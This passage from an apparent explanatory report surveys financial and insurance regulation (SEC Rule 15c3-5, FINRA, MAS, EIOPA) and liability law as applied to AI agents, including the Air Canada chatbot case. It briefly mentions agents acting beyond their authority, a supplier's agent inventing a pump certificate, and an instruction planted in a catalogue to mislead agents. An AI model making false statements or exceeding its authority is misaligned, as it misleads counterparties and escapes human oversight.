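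The clearest binding rule is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010. It requires a broker-dealer with market access to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, look erroneous in price or size, or duplicate other orders in apparent error. With narrow exceptions, the broker-dealer must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards. It must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them. These duties apply whether a person, a conventional program or an agent produced the order.

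The commission first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes in August 2012. Knight lost more than $460 million and paid a $12 million penalty in 2013. The rule doesn't require a broker to compensate a customer whose agent placed an order within the limits based on a false story.

FINRA, which oversees American broker-dealers, has binding rules on supervision. In a 2024 notice, it reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology, including tools bought from vendors. In its 2026 oversight report, it warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and that their many steps can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to require human involvement and how to record agents' actions. Both documents explain existing duties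 without creating new ones.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk for American banks. They asked banks to have people independent of the developers challenge their models, and to manage the risks of models bought from vendors. The agencies wrote the guidance for quantitative models, so a bank has to check whether the current version covers language-model agents.

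In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly include agents. Boards and senior managers would be expected to oversee AI risk, and firms to keep an inventory of their AI systems and apply stronger controls to the ones that matter most. Breaking such guidelines isn't an offence in Singapore, but it can affect how the authority assesses a firm.

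In August 2025, the European insurance supervisor EIOPA issued an opinion explaining to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI, including record-keeping and human oversight. EIOPA says that insurers remain responsible for systems they buy from others. The opinion is guidance on laws that are binding, so an insurer whose automated system pays a false claim can't expect to satisfy its supervisor by blaming the software vendor, although it may be able to recover money from the vendor under their contract.

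None of these texts covers a manufacturer buying pumps. Its losses depend mostly on its contracts and on general commercial law.

### When the supplier's own agent made the false statement

A company can be liable for false information its software gives customers. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had received wrong information about bereavement fares from its website chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That passenger was a consumer, and it is less clear who is liable when one company's agent makes a false statement to another company's agent and no person reads it.

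Suppose Supplier B's agent tells the buyer's agent that the pump has a valid certificate, but it doesn't. If the contract promises a certified pump, the buyer may have a claim for breach even if nobody at B intended to deceive. Fraud is harder to prove because it usually requires that someone knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Courts have rarely had to decide whose knowledge counts when an agent invented the certificate.

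B could also argue that the buyer shouldn't have relied on the statement, because the issuer's register was public and the buyer's agent never checked it. The tribunal didn't expect Air Canada's passenger to check one page of the website against another, but a court might expect more of a company with a purchasing department.

The evidence may be split between the two companies. B's log could show that its agent sent "certification pending", while the buyer's log records only "certified". Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between different organisations' agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. If a third party planted an instruction in B's catalogue, both companies may be victims, and their contract may not specify which bears the loss.

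A contract can settle some of this in advance. It can state that only a signed quote counts as the supplier's offer, require both sides to keep their agents' messages for a fixed period, and specify who pays if an agent's statement turns out to be false, though a supplier's promise to pay helps only if it has the money.
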